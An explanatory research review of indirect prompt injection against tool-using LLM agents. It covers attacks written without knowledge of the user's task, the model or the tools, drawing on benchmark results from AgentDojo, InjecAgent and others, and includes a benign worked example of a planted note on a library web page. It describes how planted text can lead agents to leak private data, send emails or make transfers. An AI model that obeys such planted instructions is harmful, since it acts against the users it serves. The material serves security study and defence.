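# Prompt injections written without knowing an agent's task or tools

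## How agents come to follow planted text, and what the attacker may not know

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker plants instructions in text the model processes, and the model follows them as though they came from the person or company it works for. The attack matters most for agents, which are language models that carry out a user's request by calling tools in several steps. Tools are functions for actions such as sending an email, opening a web page or making a payment. Agents read a lot of text that their users did not write, so anyone who can edit a web page, send an email or share a file has a way to plant instructions.

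An attacker who plants text in a web page often doesn't know which agent will open it, what that agent's user wants, or whether the agent can send email. Injections written without such knowledge have to be generic, and how well they work depends a good deal on which facts the attacker lacks.

### The agent's working loop

An agent starts with a system prompt from the developer, which sets out its role and describes its tools, and a request from the user. The model then produces either an answer or a tool call, which names a function and the arguments to pass to it. The software around the model executes the call and appends the result to the text. The model processes the whole text again, from the system prompt to the newest result, and produces the next step.

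*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a defence against injection, describes an agent's loop with a formula. At step t the agent's context is Hₜ = (T, A₁…Aₜ₋₁, O₁…Oₜ₋₁), where T is the user's task, the As are the agent's past actions and the Os are the observations its tools returned. The model draws its next action from a probability distribution that depends on this context, Aₜ ~ π(· | Hₜ), and the new observation Oₜ joins the context for step t+1. The loop stops when the model produces a step with no tool call. The formula does not give T a different standing from the Os. An attacker who controls part of one observation therefore controls part of every later context, and can shift every later action.

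The model's input also mixes text from different sources. A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), so the software joins the conversation into one sequence and puts a marker before each message to show whether it came from the developer, the user or a tool. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) points out that only these markers separate the messages; the model's architecture has no second channel for untrusted text. Providers also place the markers differently. Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, tells developers to return a tool's result inside a message with the role "user", in a block labelled as a tool result, while some other interfaces have a separate role for tools.

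Developers train their models to give the sources different weight. OpenAI describes a "chain of command" that assigns each instruction a level of authority, and reports that training on conflicts between more and less trusted instructions makes models more robust to injections in tool results. Such training makes models tend to follow the more trusted instruction, but the right wording can overcome that tendency. In December 2025 the NCSC, the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre, called such systems "inherently confusable" and advised designers to rely more on safeguards outside the model that limit what it can do.

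The most direct evidence on why the markers fail is that models internally represent text that reads like a user's message in much the same way wherever it appears. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify from a model's internal activations which role it assigns to a piece of text. They trained the probes on identical passages of ordinary web text wrapped in each of five role markers, so the probes could learn only the differences the markers produced. They then took 200 real conversations and put the user-style text behind tool markers. Across four open models, the probes gave the user role a probability of 76 to 88% and the tool role never more than 20%, even though the markers labelled the text as tool text.

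Ye and colleagues then linked this to behaviour. They had an agent summarise a web page containing a fixed command to upload a private file, and varied only the framing around the command, using 212 templates. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent uploaded the file 2% of the time in the group where the command registered least as user text, and 70% of the time in the group where it registered most.

The probes cover models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that the finding holds in larger ones. Fake user commands also usually fail. In a separate test by the same researchers, a standard injection of this kind succeeded in 26% of runs on the small open model gpt-oss-20b, but in only 0 to 2% on every other model tested. Ye and colleagues attribute this resistance to models having memorised familiar attack patterns. If they are right, success rates measured with well-known wording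 understate how often unfamiliar wording could succeed.

### Indirect prompt injection

The name and the first systematic treatment come from Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work on malicious prompts had assumed that the attacker was the person typing. Greshake and colleagues observed that once an application retrieves web pages or emails, a third party with no access to the application can write into the model's input. Indirect prompt injection is the planting of instructions in outside content that an agent reads while working for its user. (Some researchers call the same thing environment injection, as Deng, Gui and Zhang (2026), in *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web*, note.)

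Greshake and colleagues built a chat application on OpenAI's models and gave it mock tools for searching, viewing and fetching pages, reading and sending email, looking up contacts and storing notes. They described these tools in the application's initial prompt, much as developers do for agents now. In one demonstration, an incoming email made the assistant look up the user's contacts and send them the same injection. In another, the assistant stored part of the injection in its notes, and the injection took effect again when a user in a new session asked about the last conversation. The researchers also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's GPT-4 search assistant, which could read the page open in the user's browser. They could steer it with instructions in an HTML comment, which the page doesn't display to visitors. These demonstrations were qualitative, and those with the mock application used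 prepared content. They don't show how often such an attack would work.

A harmless example shows the parts. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the web page of a village library. The agent has a tool for opening pages and a tool for sending messages. Below the opening hours, somebody has added a note, addressed to automated readers, with a request to send the word "hello" to a certain address. The run then goes like this:

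1. The context holds the system prompt, with its descriptions of the two tools, and the user's request for a summary.
2. The model produces a call to open the library's page.
3. The software fetches the page and appends its text to the context, including the note.
4. The model processes a context that now contains two requests, one for a summary and one for a message, and produces its next step.

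If that step is a summary, the injection has failed. If it is a call to the messaging tool, the software sends the greeting and appends a confirmation. The agent may well then write a good summary, and the user could notice nothing. The agent might also send the greeting and never return to the summary, or it might stop and ask the user what to do about the note.

The payload is the whole planted note. It contains the attacker's goal, which is the action the attacker wants (here, the greeting), and the wrapper, which is the surrounding wording meant to make the agent act on that goal. If the greeting were replaced with a private document, the same steps would amount to theft. The damage depends on the agent's tools, and the NCSC advises designers to assume the worst that could follow from giving the attacker direct access to them.

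### What the attacker may not know

Whoever wrote the library note did not need to know that the user wanted a summary, but the greeting could be sent only if the agent had some way to send messages. An attacker may lack several such facts, and the effect on the attack depends on which ones are missing.

An attacker who does not know the user's request will find it hard to pass their goal off as part of the job. Not knowing the request also limits which goals they can pursue. He et al. distinguish attacks that need a tool the user's task does not call for, such as a payment during an email summary, from attacks that only change the arguments of a call the agent was going to make anyway, such as the content of a post the user wanted published. The second type is harder to stop, because taking away unneeded tools does not help, but the attacker has to know or guess that the agent will make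 the call.

An attacker who doesn't know what a tool is called or how to format its arguments may still be able to get the agent to use it. Hofer and colleagues observe that the agent's context typically already contains the tool descriptions and calling conventions, so a payload can steer the model towards using them without spelling them out. In tests by Greshake and colleagues, a payload told the chatbot to persuade the user "without raising suspicion" but named no technique. The chatbot made small talk about the user's job and then asked whether the user wrote under a real name. They concluded that an attacker might need to state only the goal. None of this helps if the agent has no tool for the action.

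The names of the user and the model matter less. A name can make a wrapper more convincing, and an attacker who knows the model can choose wording that has worked on it before.

The attacker also may not know the surrounding content, including how long the document is, what else the agent has read, and where the payload falls within that text. Greshake and colleagues encountered this problem with GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool. Injections hidden in code comments worked in small examples but were much less effective in larger applications, because Copilot selects which snippets reach the model using rules that outsiders do not know.

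How much an attacker knows depends largely on the channel. An attacker who emails a particular employee knows the person's name and can assume that an assistant reading the message has some email functions, while one who edits a public web page knows almost nothing about the agents that will read it.

### Three cases

A payload is task-agnostic if its author did not know what the user asked for, and tool-agnostic if its author did not know which tools the agent has. Combining these two properties gives three cases.

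| Case | User's request | Agent's tools | The attacker's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted goal | Unknown | Known | Puts a generic wrapper around an action that the agent is able to perform |
| Fixed goal | Known or guessed | Unknown | Wants one particular action and cannot tell whether the agent has a tool for it |
| Fully blind | Unknown | Unknown | Can fit neither the wrapper to the task nor the goal to the tools |

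A doctored product review plausibly fits the fixed-goal case. An agent reading it is probably helping someone shop, but it may not be able to place an order. A comment on a busy public forum is closer to the fully blind case, since agents could come across it during almost any task.

The common benchmarks test fitted goals. AgentDojo, which Hofer and colleagues used, combines ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging environments. It also runs each attacker's goal by itself, as if a user had requested it, to see whether the agent can achieve it. Some goals presuppose more than the right tools. For example, Hofer and colleagues quote the goal of deleting a file with a particular ID number, which an outsider would have no obvious way of learning. InjecAgent, an older benchmark for agents with tools, also uses a static set of test cases.

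Hofer and colleagues state the assumption openly. They follow Kerckhoffs's principle, the rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows its design, and give the attacker full knowledge of the prompt templates and tool descriptions. Their "task-universal" attacker lacks only the user's task and the details of the environment. The "realistic attacker" that He and colleagues define doesn't know the agent's architecture, its defences or the task, and cannot watch the agent run. But they also test on AgentDojo, where the goals suit the tools by design, so only the wrapper is generic.

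Assuming a well-informed attacker makes sense when testing a defence, because a defence that survives such an attacker should also survive one who knows less. But that assumption is a poor basis for estimating what an untargeted payload on the open web will achieve.

### Measuring success

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal. AgentDojo checks the simulated environment after each run, for example to see whether an email was sent, so an agent that only says it will send the email does not count as hijacked.

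When a test chooses the attacker's goal to fit the agent's tools, its success rate is too high for an attacker who doesn't know the tools. Suppose a payload succeeds in 5% of runs on agents that can send messages, but only one in five of the agents that read the page can send them. The attacker should then expect the payload to succeed in about 1% of runs, even if the test was otherwise realistic.

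Researchers also report utility under attack, the share of user tasks that the agent still completes with the payload present, and compare it with the share it completes without a payload. This lets them detect payloads that derail an agent without achieving their goal. The share completed without a payload also helps researchers avoid mistaking incompetence for resistance. Hofer and colleagues found that Gemma3-4B was harder to hijack than the similarly small Qwen3-4B, but it was also worse at its ordinary tasks. They suspect that Gemma seems robust partly because it can't follow complicated instructions from anyone.

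Success@N is the share of test cases in which at least one of N separate attack attempts succeeds. It can be far higher than the attack success rate. Suppose two attacks are each tested on ten cases, with four attempts per case and one run per attempt. The first succeeds in all four attempts on one case and fails on the rest, so its attack success rate (4 of 40 runs) and its success@4 (1 of 10 cases) are both 10%. The second succeeds exactly once on each of four cases, so its attack success rate is also 10%, but its success@4 is 40%.

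Hofer and colleagues saw this pattern on GPT-5, a frontier model when they ran their tests. They used an automated search in which one language model writes injections against another. They tested each kind of payload on 80 pairings of a user task with an attacker's goal, with four separately produced payloads per pairing and six runs per payload, for a total of 1,920 runs per kind. Payloads tailored to a single known task had an attack success rate of 4.5%, and task-agnostic payloads had a rate of 4.7%, so each kind succeeded in about 90 runs. The task-agnostic successes were spread over 24 pairings (a success@N of 30%), while the tailored successes were concentrated in about 11 (about 14%).

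The six runs behind each attempt also explain how success@N could exceed four times the attack success rate, which would be its ceiling with one run per attempt. Success@N figures from different studies are comparable only when both N and the number of runs per attempt match. The attack success rate is the better guide to the odds for an attacker with one email and one target, who gets a single run, while success@N is more relevant to an attacker who can plant many variants and needs only one to work.

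## What not knowing the user, model or task costs the attacker

An attacker who doesn't know the user's name can leave it out, but the rest of the wrapper still has to work on whichever model reads it, during whatever task the user has set. Most measurements of how much this missing knowledge hinders attackers come from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Hofer and colleagues used. Its design gives attackers help that they wouldn't have on the open web.

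### How AgentDojo sets up an attack

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates four workplaces: an office with email, a calendar and a cloud drive; a team that messages on Slack; a bank; and a travel agency. Each contains invented data, and together they have 74 tools for reading and changing it. There are 97 tasks for users, such as counting the appointments on a certain day or paying a bill, and 27 goals for attackers. The attackers' goals take between one and twenty steps and range from sending a generic email to passing on a security code.

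To form attack cases, they paired every user task with every attacker's goal from the same workplace:

40 × 6 (office) + 21 × 5 (Slack) + 20 × 7 (travel) + 16 × 9 (bank) = 629

Each case stays within one workplace, so an agent that can only make travel bookings never receives a payload meant to trigger a bank transfer.

The benchmark also helps the attacker by putting payloads into content the agent needs to open, which it identifies from a list of tool calls that solve each user task. On GPT-4o, payloads near the end of a tool's output worked best, with an average success rate of up to 70%. Someone who adds a comment to a public page can't choose which agents will open it, and may not control what text follows the comment.

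Debenedetti and colleagues judge success by checking the workplace's data rather than asking a language model, because a payload that hijacks the agent might also hijack a model used as the judge.

Even with this help, results varied widely. A generic payload succeeded on GPT-4o in 92% of the Slack cases, possibly because attackers control much of what the Slack tools return. The same payload never achieved one of the travel goals, which required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information. The agent often did only one of the two.

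### Names

That payload is written to look like a message from the user to the model, with a request to carry out the attacker's goal before the original task. It has slots for the user's name and the model's name. Debenedetti and colleagues varied both names in tests on GPT-4o, then one of the most capable models available.

The payload succeeded in 45.8% of cases when it named neither the user nor the model, and in 47.7% when it named both correctly, a difference of 12 cases out of 629. A wrong user name cut the rate to 23.2%, and a wrong model name cut it to 23.7%.

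These figures show when guessing the user's name would have paid. The right user name alone gave a success rate of 46.1%. If the attacker's guess is right with probability p, the expected success rate is 46.1p + 23.2(1 − p), and the guess beats leaving the name out only if

46.1p + 23.2(1 − p) > 45.8, so p > 22.6/22.9 ≈ 0.99

The attacker would have to guess the name correctly about 99% of the time for guessing to help. That threshold is imprecise because the 0.3-point gain from a correct name amounts to two cases. But even if the true gain were 4 points, the guess would have to be right 85% of the time. Adding only the model's name didn't help even when it was correct (the success rate was 44.8%).

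*Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues, 2025) found a much smaller penalty for guessing wrong. It used the same wrapper and model, GPT-4o, in AgentDojo's banking suite, with goals that asked the agent to email personal data to the attacker.

| Names in the payload | Debenedetti and colleagues, four workplaces | Alizadeh and colleagues, bank only |
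|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 12.69% |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | 11.1% |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | 11.1% |
| Right user | 46.1% | 15.8% |
| Right model | 44.8% | 14.25% |
| Both right | 47.7% | 16.79% |

In the bank study, guessing the user's name helps the attacker if at least a third or so of guesses are right (1.59/4.70). For most attackers, this is the opposite of what the larger study suggests. But the bank study is smaller and therefore a weaker guide. Its main test had 64 combinations of user task and attacker's goal, and if the name test used the same 64, the 1.59-point penalty is equivalent to about one combination.

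Neither study establishes why a wrong name makes an injection less effective. It may be because a message from "Jane" looks out of place to an agent whose context shows that it works for Bob.

Leaving the names out weakened the attack only slightly in both studies, by 1.9 points in one and 4.1 in the other. The choice of goal mattered far more. In the main test by Alizadeh and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 93% of cases when the payload asked for the user's account balance and address, and in none when it asked only for the password.

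These results are now out of date. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) ran six of AgentDojo's handwritten templates against newer models. On GPT-5-nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, the best of the six succeeded in only 1.6% of cases, so getting the user's or model's name right or wrong can make little difference.

### One payload for many tasks

Not knowing the user's request hurts the attacker more, because the attacker then can't fit the wrapper to it. Hofer and colleagues measured the loss by running the same automated search twice, once for payloads tailored to a single task and once for payloads meant to work on many.

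They define the tailored payload as

x* = argmaxₓ P(y* | C(f, x))

Here f is the part of the agent's context that the attacker can't change, including the system prompt, the tool definitions and the user's request. The attacker's text is x, and C inserts it into the email or document that the agent will read. The attacker wants the model to output y*, and the formula gives the x that makes this output most probable.

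For a task-agnostic payload, the attacker has k practice cases and looks for one text that does best on all of them together:

x* = argmaxₓ [ P(y₁* | C(f₁, x)) + … + P(yₖ* | C(fₖ, x)) ]

Each practice case has its own request, tools and attacker's goal. In the experiments, the injections shared only the wrapper text, and each wrapper contained the goal for its own case.

Adding up success rates across the practice cases favours wrappers that work on many of them. Suppose there are three cases. A wrapper that succeeds 90% of the time on the first and never on the others scores 0.9. A wrapper that succeeds 40% of the time on each scores 1.2 and wins, but an attacker who knew that the first case would come up would do better with the other wrapper.

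In the search that worked best, a language model wrote the payloads. An attacker who can reach the target only over the internet can't see the probabilities in the formulas, so the search used another model's scores instead. The search used 18 practice cases, which paired three user tasks with two goals in each of the office, Slack and bank workplaces. The 80 test pairings combined five user tasks with four goals in each of those three workplaces and in the travel agency, which the search never used. Some of the test pairings had also been practice cases.

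With GPT-5 writing the payloads, not knowing the task cost nothing. With the smaller GPT-5-mini writing them, it cost most of the attack's success.

| Agent's model | Model writing the payloads | Tailored to one task | Task-agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 | 44.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | GPT-5-mini | 36.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 2.8% | 0.4% |

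The weaker writer lost 71% of its success on Qwen3-4B when it had to write for many tasks, and 86% on GPT-5. Hofer and colleagues report that it settled on solutions that worked for individual tasks and failed elsewhere. So how much success an attacker loses by not knowing the task depends heavily on the attacker's skill, or on the skill of the model the attacker can get to do the writing. A test that uses a weak writer will overstate the loss for a well-equipped attacker.

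The preference for breadth may explain the gap in success@4 on GPT-5, which was 30% for task-agnostic payloads and about 14% for tailored ones.

The task-agnostic payloads never succeeded against GPT-5 in the travel agency, although they did at least as well on new combinations of task and goal from the three practice workplaces as on the practiced ones. All of their roughly 90 successful runs came from the other 60 pairings, where the success rate works out to about 6% and the share of pairings hijacked at least once to 40%.

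Hofer and colleagues conclude that the search had fitted the wrappers to the kinds of workplace used in it. The travel agency may also be harder to attack. On Qwen3-4B, a bare request with no wrapper succeeded in about a quarter of Slack runs and a fifth of bank runs, but almost never in the travel agency. But the task-agnostic wrappers tuned on Qwen3-4B were only slightly less successful when used in the travel agency. One unfamiliar workplace isn't enough to settle this, but an attacker who faces a resistant model may need to know what sort of job the agent does, even if the exact request is unnecessary.

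### Why generality can be cheap

According to Hofer and colleagues, not knowing the user, model or task hinders the attacker only slightly, partly because the agent's context already contains tool descriptions. The context often also contains the file names and addresses that an action requires, so the model can construct the tool call once the wrapper gets it to act on the attacker's goal.

Results from Chen and colleagues fit this explanation, since knowing the tools in detail brought no consistent advantage when the agent had the right tools anyway. One of the six AgentDojo templates they tested, Tool Knowledge, draws on knowledge of the agent's tools. They also tested a generic template, Important Instructions. Tool Knowledge succeeded less often on Gemini-2.5-flash (15.5% against 23.6%). The two were level on GPT-4.1-nano at about 20%, and both were close to zero on GPT-5-nano. Tool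 Knowledge succeeded more often on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (5.7% against 3.4%), but they tested that model only in the bank. It was also the only template to succeed on Meta-SecAlign-70B (3.1%), a model trained to resist injections.

Hofer and colleagues suggest that practising on many tasks may also improve the search by keeping it from getting stuck on wording that is only slightly better than similar alternatives. They saw the same pattern with a second method, which uses the model's internal gradients to choose strings of characters that mostly look like noise. Its task-agnostic payloads succeeded in 24.1% of runs on Qwen3-4B, and its tailored ones in 23.0%. These differences are small enough to be chance, so the safer conclusion is that generality did no harm. Some wording, such as a claim to be the system administrator, doesn't depend on the agent's task at all, although GPT-5 mostly ignored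 that claim.

An injection that relies on the agent to fill in missing details can fail because the agent may ask the user for them instead. Hofer and colleagues found that GPT-5 often replied to an injection by saying it needed more details, even when the payload included instructions to ask no questions and assume sensible defaults. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 asked for clarification so consistently that it broke AgentDojo's test procedure. Most attacks of this kind fail once the agent asks the user a question, since they depend on the agent acting alone.

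### What the attacker still knew

The claim that a general attack loses little effectiveness applies more narrowly than it seems from the 45.2% and 44.6% figures, because the attacker who did not know the task in the study by Hofer and colleagues still had the tool definitions and goals that suited the agent's tools. The model writing the payloads also had information on which sets of tools the practice agents had and how varied the attackers' goals were. It could try a wrapper on all 18 practice cases, get the average score and the share of successes, and try again.

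An attacker on the open web may be able to imitate part of this. Anyone can set up an agent with common email and calendar tools, invent some tasks and practise on them. The usefulness of the practice will depend on how closely the invented workplace resembles the real one, and the failure in the travel agency on GPT-5 suggests that the match may have to be close.

Practice can't guarantee that the goal will suit the agent that reads the payload. Suppose a payload asks for a bank transfer, and the agents that read it are spread evenly across the 97 user tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark. Only 16 of those tasks give the agent banking tools. A wrapper that succeeds 45% of the time when the agent has those tools would succeed about 7% of the time overall, without any change in its wording or in the model's resistance.

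Hofer and colleagues therefore showed that an attacker loses little by using a generic wrapper when the goal inside it fits the agent. Their result is weak evidence about an attacker who has to choose the goal without knowing the agent's task or tools.

### Payloads tuned on a different model

An attacker who doesn't know which model the agent uses can also only tune a payload on a stand-in. Hofer and colleagues had tuned the noise-like strings on Qwen3-4B. They took 20 pairings in which the strings had worked on that model and ran them unchanged on seven others.

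On Qwen3-32B, a model from the same family that is eight times larger, the task-agnostic strings kept about three quarters of their success rate, falling from 47.5% to 36.0%. The tailored strings kept about 40% of theirs, falling from 61.3% to 24.7%. Text that works across many tasks may depend less on the quirks of one model, though this is a single comparison between related models.

The strings mostly failed on models outside the original model's family. Tailored and task-agnostic strings each succeeded in under 2% of runs on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, tailored strings succeeded in 1.9% of runs and task-agnostic ones in 7.7%. The researchers had picked pairings where the strings worked on the original model, so a random selection would probably have done even worse.

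Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTVIGIL*, tested payloads on both unfamiliar tasks and unfamiliar models, so their results allow a comparison of the two. Their system, AgentVigil, adapts fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many automatically varied inputs. They tuned payloads on an agent running OpenAI's o3-mini, using 142 pairings from AgentDojo. They then tested the five best on 173 other pairings and on three other models, alongside AgentDojo's handwritten payloads.

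| Agent's model | AgentVigil, practice pairings | AgentVigil, unseen pairings | Handwritten, unseen pairings |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 71% | 65% | 34% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% | 43% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 19% | 25% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 4% | 8% |

On o3-mini, the tuned payloads' success rate fell by six points on unseen pairings. Unfamiliarity may explain only part of that drop, because the handwritten payloads, which nobody had tuned on either set, also did slightly worse on the second set (34%, against 38% on the first). Changing the model had a much larger effect. The tuned payloads were almost twice as good as the handwritten ones on o3-mini but worse on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so an attacker who expected either of those models would have done better to copy a known template.

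However, payloads do not always do worse on a model they were not tuned on. Wang and colleagues also tuned payloads on GPT-4o for agents that browse websites. These payloads succeeded in 59% of unseen cases on GPT-4o and in 67% on Gemini-2-flash-exp, which was not used in the tuning. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they again did worse than handwritten ones, at 42% against 51%.

AgentVigil's results are weaker evidence about attackers who don't know the task than the small drop on unseen pairings suggests. A pairing counted as a success if any of the five payloads worked, so a single payload would succeed less often. Wang and colleagues split the pairings at random within each workplace, so an "unseen" pairing could combine a familiar request with a familiar goal. The templates they started from could also contain a slot for the user's task, and wherever a payload kept that slot, the test filled in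 a request that a real attacker would not know.

### Reusing a payload in another workplace

Chen and colleagues set a harder test, in which the attacker did not know the task or, for most targets, the model. Their method, AutoInject, trains a small language model to write the text that follows a plain statement of the attacker's goal. On a later version of AgentDojo with 949 cases, text tuned separately for each pairing and each target succeeded in 58.0% of cases on Gemini-2.5-flash, 48.0% on GPT-4.1-nano and 11.5% on GPT-5-nano.

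They then took texts tuned on GPT-5-nano for five banking pairings and reused them on eight pairings drawn from all four workplaces. The success rate was 55.8% on Gemini-2.5-flash, 20.0% on GPT-4.1-nano, 10.0% on GPT-5-nano, 48.3% on GPT-4o-mini and 15.0% on Gemini-2.0-flash. The reused texts did nearly as well as the separately tuned ones on two of the three models that appear in both tests, but were less than half as successful on GPT-4.1-nano. The comparison is loose because the cases differ and each of the eight pairings accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the success rate.

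The same researchers also held the attacker's goal fixed and reused texts across the bank's 16 user tasks. This should be easier, since the texts stayed in the workplace where they had been tuned. Yet the success rate on Gemini-2.5-flash was 1.7%, compared with 55.8% in the test across the four workplaces. One test used a single goal and the other at most eight, so the choice of goals could account for much of this gap. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often reused text works on that model in general.

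For comparison, Chen and colleagues ran RL-Hammer, an earlier attack from *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025) that also trains a model to write injections. They trained it on GPT-5-nano with 114 banking cases, compared with AutoInject's five pairings. On the same eight pairings, RL-Hammer succeeded in 25.0% of runs on GPT-5-nano, compared with 10.0% for AutoInject. But it succeeded only on the two banking pairings and, despite the additional training, failed on all six from other workplaces. This resembles what happened to the wrappers tuned on GPT-5 in the travel agency, although the method was different and the model was smaller.

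Reuse in a new workplace also did more damage to the user's task. When Chen and colleagues tuned the text to each pairing, they rewarded text that left the user's task intact, and GPT-5-nano completed 90% of user tasks under attack, compared with 80% without one. With the reused texts, GPT-5-nano completed 41% of the user tasks in the eight pairings, down from 75%. On Gemini-2.5-flash, where reuse hijacked the agent most often, the share fell from 50% to 7%. An attacker who doesn't know the task may therefore get the action they want but leave the user without an answer, which gives the user a reason to check what the agent did.

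## Asking for an action when the tools are unknown

Chen and colleagues moved payloads from one workplace to another, but every agent in their tests still had tools for the action the payload requested. Someone who plants text on a public page can't be sure an agent that reads it will have the right tools. They can describe the effect they want and let the agent choose a tool, ask for something most agents can do, or only try to change what the agent tells its user.

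### Describing the effect

An agent's context lists its tools, so an attacker can inject a request to send an email or make a booking and leave the agent to pick the tool, format the call and fill in missing details.

Attackers seem to lose little by not knowing the tool's name. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports that on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, payloads that spelled out the exact tool and its arguments succeeded 34.2% of the time, while a generic wrapper that did neither succeeded 57.7% of the time. The figures come from separate tables, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the results of Chen and colleagues on Gemini-2.5-flash. The name may not matter much to the agent either. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), the attack success rate in AgentDojo fell by half a percentage point, well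 within the margin of error, when researchers added threatening words to the name of the tool that an attack needed.

Missing details do more harm. To build the *InjecAgent* benchmark, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write attackers' goals for particular tools, and about 30% of the drafts lacked something the tool required. One draft asked the agent to sell 50 units of Bitcoin but didn't say for which currency. An agent would have had to ask, so the researchers added "for USD" by hand. They made such repairs so that they wouldn't count an agent as resisting an attack when it had only stopped to ask for a missing detail. An attacker who has never seen the tool's definition would probably leave out more than GPT-4 did, and cannot repair the payload after watching it fail.

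The measured success rate of a vague payload depends on the scoring. AgentDojo's check requires the right arguments. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence, also uses a relaxed count that includes calls to the target tool with wrong or incomplete arguments. A vague payload could do well on the relaxed count without gaining the attacker anything.

Whatever the wording, the agent also needs a suitable tool. If 60% of the agents that read a page have one, and 5% of those comply, the share hijacked is

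0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03, or 3%

Injections succeed less often when their goal requires several tools. To steal private data, an agent needs one tool to fetch the data and another to send it. If only half of the agents with the first tool also have the second, the share falls to 1.5%. If 30% of the remaining attempts then fail because a necessary detail is missing, it falls to about 1%.

### Asking for something most agents can do

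An attacker can raise the 60% by asking for an action that more agents can perform. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark with injections in emails, group chats, files and web pages, divides an agent's possible actions into replies in ordinary language and tool calls. Practically every agent can write a reply, but tools vary. The attacker can guess some of them from the channel that carries the injection. An agent that opened one web page can probably open another, and an agent that read an email has some access to a mailbox, though it may not have permission to send.

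A request to open a link is therefore more likely to work than a request for a bank transfer. The agent must still consider the link relevant to its work and be allowed to visit addresses its user never mentioned. The attempt fails if the developer limits the agent to certain sites, or if the text arrived through a search service and the agent has no browser. Even if the agent opens the link, the attacker may gain little, because any further instructions on the page also require suitable tools.

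The attacker can do better by aiming at one type of agent. Coding agents, which write and edit software, generally have a tool for running commands on the user's computer. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) targets this tool because it is universal among such agents and can do severe damage. Because of that potential damage, developers often put safeguards around it. So even if almost every coding agent that reads a payload has the tool, the payload might still fail because the agent asks the user to approve the command.

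### Changing the answer

A payload that only changes the agent's reply needs no tool. In an example from Debenedetti and colleagues, a user asks for a hotel recommendation, and one hotel's listing contains an injection telling the agent always to pick that hotel. Another example, from He and colleagues, is text that makes an agent write a biased review of a research paper.

An injection that doesn't rely on tools can change what the agent recommends, but the user then has to act on the recommendation. The attempt fails if the user checks other sources or if the planted claim is unrelated to the user's question. An attacker who controls a hotel listing can guess the question fairly well, but one who comments on a general forum usually can't. Avoiding tools therefore makes the attack depend more on what the user asked.

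Success rates from the common benchmarks are little guide to how well attacks that work through text alone succeed. An agent that resists every planted tool call could still recommend the wrong hotel. Zhan and colleagues count an attack as failed if the agent answers the user without carrying out the planted instruction, and the defence by He and colleagues is not meant to stop text-only attacks.

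### How benchmarks provide the missing tool

InjecAgent pairs each of 17 user requests with each of 62 attacker goals, for a total of 1,054 test cases. Each request uses a different tool that returns outside content, such as product reviews or shared notes, and each goal requires a different tool to carry out. The agent has both tools in every test case. In one case, the user asks for reviews of a dentist on Teladoc, an online medical service, and a planted review asks the agent to book an appointment with a surgeon through a separate system called EpicFHIR. A real user whose agent reads Teladoc reviews may never have given it access to EpicFHIR.

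Zhan and colleagues also chose each tool before writing the goal, which favors the attacker. They drew nine tools at random, had GPT-4 pick one that could do harm, and then had it write the instruction. An attacker on the open web starts with a goal and has to hope the agent has a tool that can carry it out.

Under these conditions, GPT-4 carried out 24% of the attacks when prompted with ReAct, a format in which the model writes out its reasoning before each action. (More insistent wording raised this to 47%.) A version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had fine-tuned to call tools carried out 6.6%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues later measured 8.3% on GPT-4o.

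All 32 data theft goals in InjecAgent require the agent to fetch private data and then email it to the attacker, so an agent without an email tool could not complete the theft. GPT-4 with ReAct fetched the data in 32.7% of cases and, when it did, emailed it to the attacker 97.7% of the time.

In some benchmarks, the attacker can add tools to the agent's set. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, assume that the attacker knows every detail of the added tools and can supply them by, for example, publishing them on a platform where developers find ready-made functions. The payload names the attack tool and forbids the use of others. Such attacks are possible, but they require more than the ability to edit a web page. The benchmark's best-known figure is an average success rate of 84.30%. This is the highest across all its kinds of attack, some of which tamper with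 the agent's memory or system prompt, and it is not a rate for indirect prompt injection.

Even ASB's success rates for indirect injection depend heavily on how the test handles tools. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that the software added the attack tools to the working set for each step, whether or not the agent had selected them. When they let GPT-4o choose from the full list, the attack success rate fell from about 70% to 9.25%. That list still included the attack tools, so an attacker who couldn't add tools would do even worse.

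AgentDojo is closer to ordinary conditions. *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* points out that it has no malicious tools. The attacker has to misuse tools that users need for their own tasks, and Debenedetti and colleagues chose the 74 tools by working out what those tasks required. But the attackers' goals still "can be executed through the environment", as *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) puts it.

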